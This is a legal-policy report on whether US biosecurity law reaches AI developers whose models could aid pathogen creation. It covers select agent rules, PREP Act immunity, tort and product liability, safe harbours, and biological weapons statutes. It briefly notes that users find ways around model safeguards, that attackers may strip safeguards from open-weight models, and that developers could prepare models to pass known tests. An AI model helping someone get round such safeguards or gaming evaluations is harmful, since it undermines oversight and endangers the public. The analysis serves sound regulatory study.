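A researcher doesn't need approval to explore one of these changes wholly on a computer, with or without AI. Carrying out the experiment requires approval, regardless of who or what planned it. If an AI agent directed robots in an automated laboratory to do the experiment, the laboratory's operator would need both registration and approval. An AI company that ran its own laboratory tests with listed agents would also have to register that laboratory, but not the model it was testing. A proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024) included a new requirement on restricted experiments, but in August 2026 the health department's section still showed no amendment since 2021.

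### The argument from section 262a(b)

The statute may allow more than the current regulations do. Section 262a(b) requires the Secretary to set and enforce safeguards and other security measures that "prevent access to such agents and toxins" by people who would use them for terrorism or another crime. The clause does not expressly limit those measures to laboratories. If a chatbot can give a user instructions for obtaining a listed virus, a rule requiring its developer to block them could be described as a measure to prevent access.

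CDC's regulation treats a person as having access to an agent if that person possesses it or has "the ability to gain possession". A government lawyer could argue that good enough instructions give someone that ability, although the drafters were presumably thinking of physical access, such as having keys to a freezer.

If a court agreed, a single valid rule could let the department get information from developers, require safeguards and punish violations. The Secretary may inspect anyone subject to regulations under section 262a(b), and anyone who breaks them is liable to the civil fines.

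Legal scholars have argued that the department could use the clause to require makers of custom DNA to check orders against a database of dangerous pathogens. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, describes their article in the *Journal of Emerging Technologies*. Federal policy on screening DNA orders currently works mainly through conditions on research funding.

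The argument works fairly well for DNA companies because they make and ship physical molecules, some of which could be select agents. A company that filled the wrong order would be transferring a select agent to an unregistered customer, and checking the order first is an obvious way to prevent that. But an AI developer ships no molecules, and its user still has to find a supplier or make the agent.

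The Institute's memorandum considers whether the department could go further and license AI models under the same clause. It calls that reading "extremely broad" and predicts that courts would find such a scheme *ultra vires* (beyond the powers Congress gave the department). It also says the department views its own authority too narrowly to try this. The memorandum argues that the department lacks the resources and expertise to regulate advanced AI models generally, but might manage a scheme for models designed for drug discovery or gene editing.

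The rest of section 262a supports the Institute's conclusion. Subsection (b) is headed "Regulation of transfers of listed agents and toxins". The paragraph after the safeguards clause addresses transfers that violate those safeguards, which suggests that Congress expected the safeguards to govern transfers. Subsection (d) says that regulations under (b) and (c) must require people to register their possession, use and transfer of listed agents, so a developer that has no listed agents has nothing to register.

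Subsection (e), which provides for security at registered laboratories, begins by stating what "regulations under subsections (b) and (c)" must include. It therefore reads more naturally as a detailed version of the instruction in (b) than as a separate provision. This weakens the argument a supporter could make that the clause in (b) must have some wider purpose because (e) already covers laboratory security.

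The Supreme Court read section 361 similarly in the eviction case, using a list of specific measures to limit the broad words around it. A licensing scheme for AI models would also have to satisfy the major questions doctrine. A much narrower rule, such as one requiring developers to block instructions for obtaining listed agents, would be less vulnerable to that doctrine, but it would still have to treat advice as a form of access. The clause can comfortably support a duty on DNA companies, but little beyond that.

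### A listed virus and an unlisted one

If a general-purpose model explains to a user how to obtain a listed virus, the developer has broken no select agent rule. The user would break the rules by possessing the virus without registration, and a supplier would break them by transferring it without approval. The programme also makes the model's advice less useful, because laboratories that hold the virus must secure it and restrict access. This example is the most favourable one for the section 262a(b) argument, because the user is seeking a listed agent.

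Suppose a skilled user asks a biological design tool for a new virus, unlike any on the list, and the tool produces a workable design. The safeguards in section 262a(b) apply to "such agents and toxins", meaning listed ones, so even the broadest reading of that clause would not cover the design. The restricted experiments provision does not apply either, unless the work also involves a listed agent or toxin.

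The user then builds the virus. The programme exists to control infectious organisms like this one, but its owner still does not need to register. The FBI does not check the people who handle it, inspectors have no right of entry under these rules, and nobody has to report its theft to CDC. This would be true even if the virus were more dangerous than anything on the list.

The list extends to some relatives of the organisms it names. A modified version of a listed virus remains a select agent unless the department excludes it as weakened. Under the programme's guidance, a hybrid built on a listed virus's backbone and replication machinery is also a select agent. A mixture of genes from listed and unlisted viruses in the same family needs careful review, and the laboratory is responsible for deciding whether it is a select agent. These provisions would cover many of the changes a scientist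 might make to a known pathogen, but not a design with little connection to one.

CDC can also list an engineered organism by description. One current entry covers viruses made by adding the SARS virus's virulence factors to the virus that causes COVID-19. But someone had to think of that combination before CDC could list it, and a design tool is useful because it can propose combinations that nobody has thought of.

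The statute allows the Secretary to add the new virus to the list once it comes to light, but the Secretary would need to consider how the virus affects people, how it spreads and whether any treatment works. For a new virus, that evidence comes from experiments or from patients. The process can also be slow. The list changes in CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) became final in December 2024 under a docket number from 2020. The department would presumably move much faster in a crisis, but the virus would already exist by the time it was listed.

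An attacker would not apply for registration whether or not the virus was listed, but the listing would still matter to the police. Possessing a listed agent without registration is itself illegal. If the virus were unlisted, investigators would have to show that the person meant to use it as a weapon or had broken some other law.

An alternative to listing organisms by name is to regulate them by what they can do. *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), a study of the select agent programme's lessons for AI, describes how a National Research Council committee considered in 2010 whether features predicted from a genetic sequence, such as the ability to cause disease, could replace the list. The committee concluded that scientists would need decades, and perhaps more than a century, to be able to predict these features with enough certainty for regulation.

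That forecast came long before researchers used AI to write working phage genomes, and it may prove too pessimistic. But those researchers still had to test their designs in the laboratory to find out which ones worked. A regulator assessing a new sequence would have a harder task, because they would need to predict its effects on people and could not test it on them.

Regulating microbes by name is difficult even when they are natural, because scientists disagree about where one species ends and another begins. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite 13 documented cases by 2016 in which such ambiguities led to the destruction of microbial collections. A list can therefore cover too much ordinary research and still miss the most serious new threat.

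### Lessons for licensing AI developers

If the rules cannot reach AI models, Congress could still copy their design. Unusually, the select agent programme regulates research as well as finished products. A laboratory must register before it receives a pathogen, because an accident or theft can happen long before anyone has a product to sell. The same is true of AI, since somebody could steal a model's weights during development. Anderson-Samways and Acharya also see an advantage in how the programme puts heavy duties on a few high-risk organisations and leaves most laboratories alone.

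The programme has used its power to refuse or withdraw permission. Between 2003 and 2016, when about 300 organisations were registered, it suspended or revoked ten registrations. From 2014 to 2021 it received 113 requests concerning possible restricted experiments. Twenty met the definition, and it refused eight of those because the work could have made a human disease harder to control. Three former CDC officials told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that registration was effective, though all three had worked as inspectors for the programme.

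According to the Federal Select Agent Program, work with select agents in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among staff and no reported illness among the public since 2003. That is a good record, but serious accidents are rare and nobody knows how many the rules have prevented. Laboratories reported 273 releases in 2024, none of which caused illness. The category includes staff exposures as well as escapes from primary containment.

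A review of about 2,250 violations found that unannounced inspections uncovered more high-risk violations than announced ones. Anderson-Samways and Acharya infer that an AI regulator should keep some of its tests secret or change them often, so that developers can't prepare a model to pass. Dugway, a US Army facility, shipped anthrax samples even though its own tests had shown that the treatment meant to make them safe had not fully worked. A developer that tests its own model may likewise release it despite a worrying result. An outside inspector with access to the results would make that harder.

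The Federal Select Agent Program's slow registration reviews are a strong argument against copying it closely. In 2024 it had 15 applications for new registrations under review, 12 of them from earlier years and two of those from 2019. It approved seven. One of the former officials said that a colleague faced a wait of about a year. AI developers can replace their leading models within months, so a year-long review might end after the model was out of date. The programme issues inspection reports faster, taking an average of 19 business days for a final report in 2025.

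Licensing also burdens useful research. In surveys from 2004 and 2005, more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had used research money for security upgrades. A later literature review found contradictory evidence on whether the programme had held back innovation. A licence for AI would probably be hardest on the university groups that build design tools, since they have far less money for compliance than the companies behind the leading chatbots.

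AI expertise may also be harder to find. Most of the programme's inspectors have advanced degrees in relevant fields, and most laboratory staff interviewed by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, thought inspectors generally knew enough. But governments have found it difficult to hire AI specialists, who can earn much more in industry.

The programme's physical controls are the hardest part to apply to an AI model. An inspector can visit the address on a certificate and count the vials to check that none is missing, but a thief can copy model weights without removing the original. Revocation works because a laboratory can hand over or destroy what it holds, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot retrieve or destroy the copies other people have downloaded. A licence would also do little to control tools that developers publish from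 other countries.

Congress would also have to decide what triggers the licence. A list of specific dangerous capabilities would be clear and easy to check, but it would go out of date as the pathogen list does. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer to combine a list with case-by-case risk judgements. They point to Canada, which licenses work on new engineered pathogens as well as listed ones and requires applicants to assess the risks. They acknowledge that such assessments are unreliable when experts cannot predict what a new organism or model will do, and suggest that AI development may then need to slow or pause until better methods exist. Section 262a does not give the Secretary the power to order either.

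## Would the PREP Act restrain an AI developer or protect it?

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005, or PREP Act, can protect an AI developer but cannot restrain one. It grants immunity from lawsuits and prohibits nothing, so the Secretary of Health and Human Services cannot use it to stop a release, require a test or demand information. A developer whose model helped design a vaccine would have a good claim to immunity if the vaccine injured a patient. If the model instead helped someone make a pathogen, the developer would have no immunity under the Act, and whether it owed the victims anything would depend on state law.

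ASPR's *Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act* describes a declaration under the Act as "specifically for the purpose of providing immunity from liability". The Secretary may attach conditions to that immunity, and these are the closest thing in the Act to a means of control. In principle, a Secretary could offer immunity only for vaccines designed with models that had passed a biosecurity test. Vaccine companies would then have a reason to choose those models, but a developer with no interest in the vaccine market could ignore the condition.

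### The declaration

Immunity begins with a declaration that the Secretary publishes in the Federal Register. Under the U.S. Code's *Targeted liability protections for pandemic and epidemic products and security countermeasures*, the Secretary must first determine that a disease or other threat to health is a public health emergency, or that there is "a credible risk" that it may become one. The declaration recommends making, testing or using particular medical products and specifies the diseases, dates, people and places the immunity covers.

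The words "credible risk" let the Secretary act earlier than under section 319, which does not address potential emergencies. In May 2026, for example, an outbreak of Andes virus on a cruise ship had caused eight confirmed or suspected cases and three deaths. HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2026) found a credible risk of a future emergency and protected those who supplied treatments to people possibly exposed on the ship and their close contacts. The named product was favipiravir, an antiviral that FDA had not approved, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS to shield drugmakers pursuing hantavirus treatments*.

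A Secretary who feared that a new AI model would help people make a particular virus could likewise issue a declaration for vaccines against that virus before anyone fell ill. This might speed up the vaccines, but the developer could go on distributing the model.

Several declarations are in force in December 2026:

- COVID-19. HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended many of the protections to 31 December 2029, although the section 319 emergency had ended in May 2023. Products that have only emergency authorisation will eventually drop out, because those authorisations are ending too.
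- Anthrax and Zika. HHS notices extended the anthrax and Zika declarations to 31 December 2027.
- Smallpox and mpox, pandemic influenza, and Ebola and Marburg. The department extended the first of these in the Federal Register in October 2022. HHS (2022) amended the influenza declaration that December, and HHS's *Notice of Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2023) amended the one for Ebola and Marburg. Recent renewals have run for about five years, so these are probably still in force.

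The Andes virus declaration ran only until 18 July 2026, with one more month for winding down. A vaccine against a newly engineered virus would normally need a new declaration.

### The other elements of immunity

*The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* (Congressional Research Service, 2022) divides the rest of the test into four elements. The defendant must be a "covered person", the claim must be for a "loss", the product must be a "covered countermeasure", and the loss must be causally related to someone receiving or using that product.

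"Loss" is the easiest element to satisfy. It includes death, physical and mental injury, fear of injury, property damage and business interruption.

A covered countermeasure is normally a drug, a biological product such as a vaccine, or a medical device. Congress added certain respirators in 2020. The product must also have reached a particular legal stage, which usually means that FDA has approved it, authorised it for emergency use or allowed researchers to test it in people. A vaccine design that exists only on a computer does not qualify.

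The Secretary can't expand this category by declaring an AI model a countermeasure. The Act bars courts from reviewing the Secretary's declarations, but according to the Andes virus notice, the statutory definitions limit which products a declaration can cover.

Covered persons include the manufacturers and distributors of a countermeasure, the people who prescribe or administer it, and those who plan programmes for its use. An AI developer would most likely claim to be a manufacturer.

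### Is an AI developer a "manufacturer"?

The Act's definition of "manufacturer" covers the company that produces a covered countermeasure and also a supplier or licenser of any "product, intellectual property, service, research tool, or component" used in designing, developing, testing or making it.

Those words fit AI developers fairly well. A biological design tool is a research tool in the ordinary sense, and access to a general-purpose model over the internet is a service. A developer that licensed its model weights to a vaccine company would be licensing intellectual property. The definition does not require the supplier to know what its customer is making or to contribute a minimum amount.

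Read literally, the definition would also cover the maker of the spreadsheet program the vaccine company used to record its results. A judge who found that odd might require a closer connection between the tool and the countermeasure. Under that test, a design tool that proposed the vaccine's main protein would still qualify, but a chatbot that only tidied up the company's laboratory notes might not.

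A further question is whether a developer that posts an open-weight model for strangers to download "supplies" it to each of them. The developer could reasonably argue that it does, because the word does not normally imply a contract or a payment. It would also need evidence, probably from the vaccine company, that the company had used its model.

No court appears to have decided whether the definition covers developers of AI models or other software used to design a countermeasure. Some signs suggest that judges would read it broadly. The Congressional Research Service reports that courts have called the Act's immunity "sweeping". Its 2025 report *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* describes a 2020 opinion by the health department's General Counsel that immunity extends even to people who "reasonably could have believed" that they were covered persons. The opinion does not bind courts, although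 the department later incorporated it into the COVID-19 declaration.

Some AI developers could qualify in other ways. The Act's "program planners" include people who give technical or scientific advice to a programme for using countermeasures, and the General Counsel thought private businesses could qualify. A company whose chatbot helped a state plan its vaccination campaign might therefore have immunity for that work. Diagnostic software can be a covered countermeasure if it is a medical device with the necessary clearance or authorisation, and its developer would then be a manufacturer in the everyday sense.

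### Two injured people

Two people might want to sue the developer of a biological design tool. One received an anthrax vaccine whose main protein the tool had proposed, and suffered nerve damage. The other caught a disease from a virus that an attacker had designed with the same tool.

| Element | Patient injured by the vaccine | Person infected by the virus |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Yes, if it covers this vaccine and its means of distribution | Perhaps, but only for products used against the disease |
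| Covered countermeasure | Yes, if FDA has licensed the vaccine | No: neither the virus nor the tool is a medical product against disease |
| Covered person | Probably, as the supplier of a research tool | No, since the tool did not contribute to a countermeasure that harmed this person |
| Claim for loss | Yes | Yes |
| Causal relationship | Yes, through the design of the vaccine | No, because the infection did not come from a countermeasure |
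| Result | Immunity, except for wilful misconduct | No immunity under the Act |

#### The patient

The patient's lawsuit would probably fail even if the patient proved that the developer was careless. The health department interprets the Act as barring claims of "negligence by a manufacturer in creating a vaccine". If the developer counts as a manufacturer, that interpretation would also bar a claim that its tool should have rejected a harmful protein.

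The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. To meet this standard, which is stricter than recklessness, the patient would have to show that the developer acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, knowingly without legal or factual justification, and in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that harm would very probably outweigh benefit.

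The procedural rules make the exception even harder to use. The patient must first apply to the government's compensation programme, and gives up the right to sue by accepting its money. The patient can sue only in the federal court in Washington, D.C., and must file an affidavit from a doctor who did not treat them. The developer does not have to hand over documents until the court has ruled on any motion to dismiss, and the patient must then prove the case by clear and convincing evidence.

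Manufacturers also have a defence that an AI developer might not be able to use. If the alleged misconduct is subject to federal health or drug regulation, it does not count as wilful unless the government has taken enforcement action that led to a penalty or similar outcome. FDA does not generally regulate the software a laboratory uses to design a vaccine.

The Act offers the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program in place of a lawsuit. The program can pay medical expenses, lost income and death benefits, but not lawyers' fees or damages for pain and suffering. Claimants must produce "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the product directly caused a serious injury or death, and they cannot ask a court to review the program's decision.

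Few claimants succeed. HRSA, the agency that runs the programme, reports in *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) that people had filed 14,760 claims by 1 June 2026. It had decided 8,004 of them, denying 7,855, and had paid 90. Some of the denied claims lacked medical records, so the figures do not show how many deserving people it turned away. But a patient could easily lose the right to sue and receive nothing in return.

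#### The person infected by the virus

The second claim falls outside the Act because a developer is a covered person only in relation to a particular countermeasure. Helping to design a vaccine does not give it immunity for everything its tool does. If the infected person later had a bad reaction to an AI-designed treatment, the Act could bar a suit over the treatment but not one over the infection.

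An accident during vaccine research would be a harder case. Suppose a laboratory used the tool to modify a virus to test a vaccine, and the virus escaped and infected a neighbour. The developer could argue that the Act applies because it covers losses connected with the "development" of a countermeasure. But the full sentence refers to losses that have a causal relationship with a countermeasure being given to or used by a person. The neighbour's illness did not result from anyone receiving the vaccine, so the argument should fail.

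The compensation programme would not help the infected person either, because it pays for injuries caused by countermeasures, not by the disease itself.

### What state tort law leaves to the victim

The infected person could still sue under tort law, the mostly judge-made state law that decides when one person must pay for harm to another. The Belfer Center explains that no AI-specific liability statute replaces tort law. In an ordinary negligence case, the infected person must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused the harm as a result.

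#### The attacker's crime

The developer would argue that the attacker caused the harm. American courts often treat a deliberate crime by someone else as a superseding cause, which breaks the legal connection between the defendant's carelessness and the injury. They make an exception when the defendant should have foreseen that kind of crime, especially if the risk of such a crime is what made the conduct careless.

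The closest comparison comes from the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, in which the attackers made their bomb with ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. Victims sued companies that had made and sold the fertiliser, but in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case. The judges reasoned that the companies could not have foreseen the attack because obtaining the right ingredients, mixing them properly and setting off such a bomb was too complicated for most people.

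This precedent helps AI developers, but its reasoning may not. A model that provides substantial biological uplift increases the number of people who can carry out an attack, and a developer that has measured this effect would struggle to call an attack unforeseeable. A victim's lawyer could show the jury Anthropic's own judgement that its model could help people make known weapons. Anthropic could reply that it had tested for the danger and added safeguards because of it.

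A company that never tested its model would have no such document, but a jury could still find it liable because a careful company would have tested. Still, a company that investigates a risk creates evidence against itself, which is one reason to offer some protection to developers that test their models.

#### Whether the model made a difference

The victim would also have to show that the attack would probably not have happened without the model. Without it, the attacker might have found the same instructions in a journal or through a competitor's chatbot. A developer would cite the 2025 bench trial, and the victim's expert would answer that it involved older models and unskilled users.

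The attacker's own records would be better evidence. If the model ran on the developer's computers, the developer might also have a log of every question and answer. With an open-weight model, any log would exist only on the attacker's machine, and the victim might never learn which model was used.

#### Product liability

Product liability can make a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness, but courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, in a case over a teenager's suicide. The ruling was an early one, and the case involved harm to the chatbot's own user, with no outside attacker.

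The infected person would then have to identify a defect. Missing or weak safeguards would be the obvious candidate, particularly if competitors had better ones. The developer of an open-weight model might argue that the attacker altered the product by removing its safeguards.

The Belfer Center describes a stricter theory of liability, based on the old rule that someone who brings a wild animal such as a tiger into a town must pay for the harm it does, however strong its cage was. Supporters argue that AI models are similarly unpredictable and that safeguards reduce the danger without removing it. The comparison works better when a model does something its user did not want. In a biological attack, the model may have done just what the attacker asked. That is closer to a criminal stealing the tiger and setting it on someone, in which case the owner would have a better defence.

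Developers might also invoke section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects internet services from liability for content that other people provide. The Belfer Center considers this defence particularly weak for design tools, because they generate new biological sequences themselves. The developer of a chatbot that repeated a published protocol would have a somewhat stronger defence, though chatbots also generate their own answers.

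#### Who could pay

A victim who overcame all these obstacles might still collect little. An epidemic could easily cause more damage than even a very large company could pay for, and many design tools come from university groups with few assets. Tort law also seldom compensates businesses for purely financial losses, such as the income a restaurant loses when its customers stay home. The Belfer Center concludes that lawsuits should not be the main way to prevent harm from design tools. It prefers safety requirements before release and controls on who may use the tools.

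### Protection for developers that test their models

Some proposals would give AI developers a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability if they meet certain conditions. *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, an essay by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recommends protecting developers that submit their models to independent biological testing and address the risks it identifies. It also recommends requiring this testing for any model the government buys or uses. SecureBio argues that because developers could already be sued, offering protection would give them a reason to look for problems early.

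The Belfer Center recommends mandatory safety rules, with safe harbours for developers that go further through independent audits, thorough adversarial testing and integration with checks on DNA orders. Liability protection is one possible reward. Under SecureBio's proposal, a developer that declined testing would lose liability protection but face no other consequence unless it sold to the government, whereas under the Belfer Center's it would also be breaking the law.

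A third approach would protect developers without requiring anything in return. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress prevent states from penalising AI developers for "a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models". An attacker who makes a virus is plainly such a third party. It is less clear whether "penalising" includes a private victim's claim for damages, but if it does, adopting the recommendation could end most of the state-law claims just described.

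The main objection to any immunity is that it weakens the incentive to take care. A developer that does not have to pay for harm may spend less on preventing it, while victims or taxpayers bear the cost of an attack. The PREP Act has the same weakness, but the FDA normally reviews a vaccine's safety before the public receives it. No federal agency has an equivalent duty to review an AI model.

Supporters can answer that a safe harbour would give up little deterrence because lawsuits over biological attacks are so hard to win. But that would also give developers little reason to accept tests in exchange for protection. They would have more reason if Congress first made liability clearer. California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, came close to combining clearer liability with this kind of protection. As the Belfer Center describes it, the bill would have required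 developers of the largest models to write and follow a safety protocol. A developer that had maintained an adequate protocol in good faith could have used it to resist liability, while one that had skipped the required tests would have started at a disadvantage in court. Only the state's attorney general could have enforced the bill, although the Belfer Center suggests that another law could let victims sue too.

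The quality of the tests matters just as much. If a trial as small as the 2025 bench trial were enough to qualify for immunity, a developer could get it for a model that doubled novices' odds of success. Models also change after testing, and users find ways around safeguards, so a result from the spring may be a poor guide to the version available in the autumn. SecureBio's requirement that developers act on the results helps only with the risks the tests find.

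Congress created a more limited form of protection in the SAFETY Act of 2002. It passed the law after the attacks of September 2001, when companies that sold anti-terrorism products feared ruinous lawsuits if an attack succeeded despite them. A company applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines the technology and decides how much liability insurance the company must carry. If victims of a terrorist attack sue over the technology, the company's liability cannot exceed that amount. A further certification can give the company a stronger defence, which it can lose if it misled the department.

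The SAFETY Act covers technology designed or obtained for the specific purpose of preventing terrorism or limiting its harm. Software that screens DNA orders or detects people misusing a chatbot could qualify, but safeguards alone would not qualify a general-purpose model.

Its design still answers part of the objection to immunity. The government reviews each technology before granting protection, whereas a PREP Act declaration can protect a whole class of suppliers without a review of how careful each one has been. Insurance also provides some money for victims, and an insurer that expects to pay claims has a reason to ask about safeguards. But insurers might find it very hard to set premiums for AI-enabled epidemics, because there are no past losses to base them on. The cap could also be far below the cost of an epidemic, which would leave most victims uncompensated unless Congress created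 a fund for them.

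## Could biological weapons crimes apply to a developer, and is a model protected speech?

The federal laws on biological weapons apply to an AI developer only if someone at the company knew of a planned crime or wanted it to happen. Carelessness is not enough, though a careless developer may owe damages to an attacker's victims. Releasing a model to the public, even after tests showed biological uplift, would probably not meet the criminal standard, but continuing to serve a customer the company knows is planning an attack could.

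The government can also ask a judge to stop biological weapons activity before an attack. It does not appear to have tried this against an AI model. If it did, the developer would argue that the First Amendment protects its model as speech, but the courts have not settled whether model weights are speech.

### What prosecutors have to prove

| Law | Forbidden act | State of mind | Maximum prison term |
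|---|---|---|---|
| Section 175(a) | Developing, acquiring or possessing a biological agent for use as a weapon, or helping a foreign state or organisation to do so | Knowledge, and a purpose that is not peaceful | Life |
| Section 175(b) | Possessing an agent of a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies | Knowledge of the possession | 10 years |
| Section 842(p) | Teaching or distributing information on how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction | Intent that it serve a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans one | 20 years |
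| Section 2339A | Giving material support for certain crimes, including violations of section 175 | Knowledge or intent that the support will serve such a crime | 15 years, or life if someone dies |
| Section 2339B | Giving material support to a foreign terrorist organisation | Knowledge that the group is a designated terrorist organisation or engages in terrorism | 20 years, or life if someone dies |

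Congress passed the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* to carry out the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons. The main offence is in section 175 of title 18 of the US Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2022). The section treats almost any purpose as a weapons purpose unless that purpose is protective, "bona fide research" or otherwise peaceful.

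The next section of the US Code, *Seizure, forfeiture, and destruction*, lets the government seize biological agents. Section 178 defines an agent as any microorganism or infectious substance, or any natural, engineered or synthesised component of one, that can cause disease or death. The definition does not depend on a list, so it includes an engineered virus that the select agent rules do not cover. Model weights are neither an agent nor a "delivery system", which means equipment specifically designed to spread an agent, or an organism or molecule that carries one. A prosecutor would therefore have to charge the developer with helping someone else.

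Section 175 makes it a crime to knowingly assist "a foreign state or any organization", which doesn't include helping a lone attacker. Section 2 of title 18 covers that help because it makes it a crime to aid or abet any federal offence, but courts require proof that the helper intended the offence to happen.

Section 842(p) directly covers instructions. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) traces it to the Oklahoma City bombing, after which a recipe for a similar bomb appeared on the internet within hours. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed punishing people who distributed such instructions if they intended or knew that someone would use them for a crime. Congress repeatedly dropped her proposal, at first choosing instead to have the Justice Department study the free speech problem. In its 1997 report, the department found that anyone could easily obtain such instructions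 and that existing law did not cover some troubling cases. It supported a version under which distributors without criminal intent would be guilty only if they knew that a particular recipient planned a crime, and Congress passed a similar law in 1999.

The law covers biological weapons because the U.S. Code defines "any weapon involving a biological agent" as a weapon of mass destruction. The planned offence must also be a federal "crime of violence", a category the Supreme Court has narrowed since 1999.

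Section 2339A defines material support broadly, covering any service, any "property, tangible or intangible", and advice based on scientific or technical knowledge. Access to a chatbot would qualify as a service, and model weights would probably qualify as intangible property. Section 2339B, which covers support to foreign terrorist organisations, uses much the same definition and does not require the supporter to know what the group will do with the help.

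A company can commit these crimes. Doyle (2023) explains in *Terrorist Material Support* that a corporation is generally liable for offences that its officers, employees or agents commit within the scope of their work and for its benefit. A chatbot that answers a terrorist's question is not an employee, and in law an "agent" is a person or company that acts for another, so prosecutors would probably need to find someone at the company who knew what was happening.

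### A user who asks a model for help

Asking a chatbot how to grow a pathogen is not in itself an offence under section 175. The person asking may be a curious student or a vaccine researcher with a peaceful purpose. Getting round a model's safeguards just to see whether it can be done is not an offence under that section either.

The user commits a crime by obtaining an agent for use as a weapon, or by attempting to. An attempt requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. Ordering DNA and equipment after a long conversation about causing an epidemic could easily qualify as an attempt, and the conversation would be excellent evidence of intent. Designing a virus only on a computer is a harder case, because the user has not developed any microorganism. A prosecutor could still argue that a finished design was a substantial step if other evidence showed that the user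 meant to build the virus.

The user cannot conspire with the model, because conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people. But anyone who has made a dangerous virus and cannot give a peaceful reason for having it may be guilty under section 175(b), even if prosecutors cannot prove a plan to use it. That offence is separate from the crime of possessing a listed select agent without registration.

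### A developer that releases a model with known uplift

Suppose a developer's own tests show that its model gives novices substantial help with a known pathogen, and the developer releases the model anyway. The developer knows the release makes an attack more likely but does not know of anyone planning one.

Section 842(p) would not apply unless the developer wanted people to use the model for violence, since the developer has no particular recipient in mind. Section 2339A requires knowledge or intent that the support will serve a crime, and knowing only that the model makes a crime more likely does not meet that requirement. Recklessness is not enough under any of these laws.

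The prosecutor might argue that releasing such a model amounts to aiding whoever later misuses it. The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a civil law on aiding terrorism. They alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms to recruit and raise money, and that the companies knew this and did too little to stop it. The justices unanimously held that these allegations were not enough to make the companies liable, as Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* reports. The Court defined aiding and abetting as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and noted that the criminal and civil rules are similar but may not be identical.

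The Court took the same approach in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico alleged that American gun makers had helped dealers sell weapons illegally to traffickers. Justice Kagan, writing for all nine justices, rejected the idea that a manufacturer is "an accomplice to every unaffiliated retailer" that it fails to make follow the law, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025).

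A developer's position is slightly weaker than Twitter's. Social media companies carried messages that ISIS had written, whereas a chatbot writes the instructions and adapts them to the user's mistakes. The developer may also have measured how much the chatbot helps. These facts make the contribution to an attack larger and easier to foresee, but the prosecutor would still lack proof that anyone at the company meant to take part in the attack.

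### A developer that ignores warnings about one customer

The prosecutor would have a much stronger case if the company knew who the attacker was. Suppose its monitoring staff find a user asking how to spread a pathogen through a building's ventilation. The user has named the building and described the people who work there. The staff tell a manager, who keeps the account open because the user pays well.

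If the manager believes the report, the company is providing a service and technical advice while knowing that the customer will use them to prepare an attack. That fits section 2339A and may fit section 842(p). Refusing to read the report would not protect the manager, because courts treat a person as knowing a fact if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.

*Taamneh* leaves room for such a case. The Court said that a supplier might be liable for providing ordinary services in an unusual way, or for selling especially dangerous goods to a terrorist group. It cited *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a drug company had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than he could have needed for his patients. Federal officials had warned the company that doctors convicted of drug offences were buying from it. The Court upheld the company's conviction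 for conspiracy.

A company that has received only vague warnings could point to *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026). Record companies sued an internet provider over its customers' music piracy after it had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement. The Supreme Court ruled for the provider, holding that a provider is liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Axios' *SCOTUS sides with Cox in landmark music piracy case* (2026) reports that Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed with the result but thought that the majority "needlessly curtails secondary liability".

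*Cox* is a copyright case, and its rule should not protect the manager in this example. Knowledge is enough under sections 842(p) and 2339A, so the prosecutor would not have to show that the company encouraged an attack or built its model for one. Still, the decision suggests that many automated alerts, most of them about harmless users, would not persuade the justices that a company had joined in a crime.

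If the customer belongs to a foreign terrorist organisation and the company knows it, a violation of section 2339B is easier to prove, because even help unrelated to weapons can count. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop that support. The order could close the group's accounts but would not affect anyone else's access to the model. The developer of an open-weight model would rarely face either charge, since it usually doesn't know who has downloaded the model.

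### Asking a judge to stop a release

Under section 177, the government can sue for an injunction, a court order to stop doing something, against conduct that section 175 prohibits. The US Code also allows an injunction against "preparation, solicitation, attempt, threat, or conspiracy" to engage in that conduct. The government can sue without a public health emergency or an injured victim, and because the case is civil, it does not have to prove its claims beyond reasonable doubt. If the section applied to AI, the government could use it to block an open-weight release before the weights became public.

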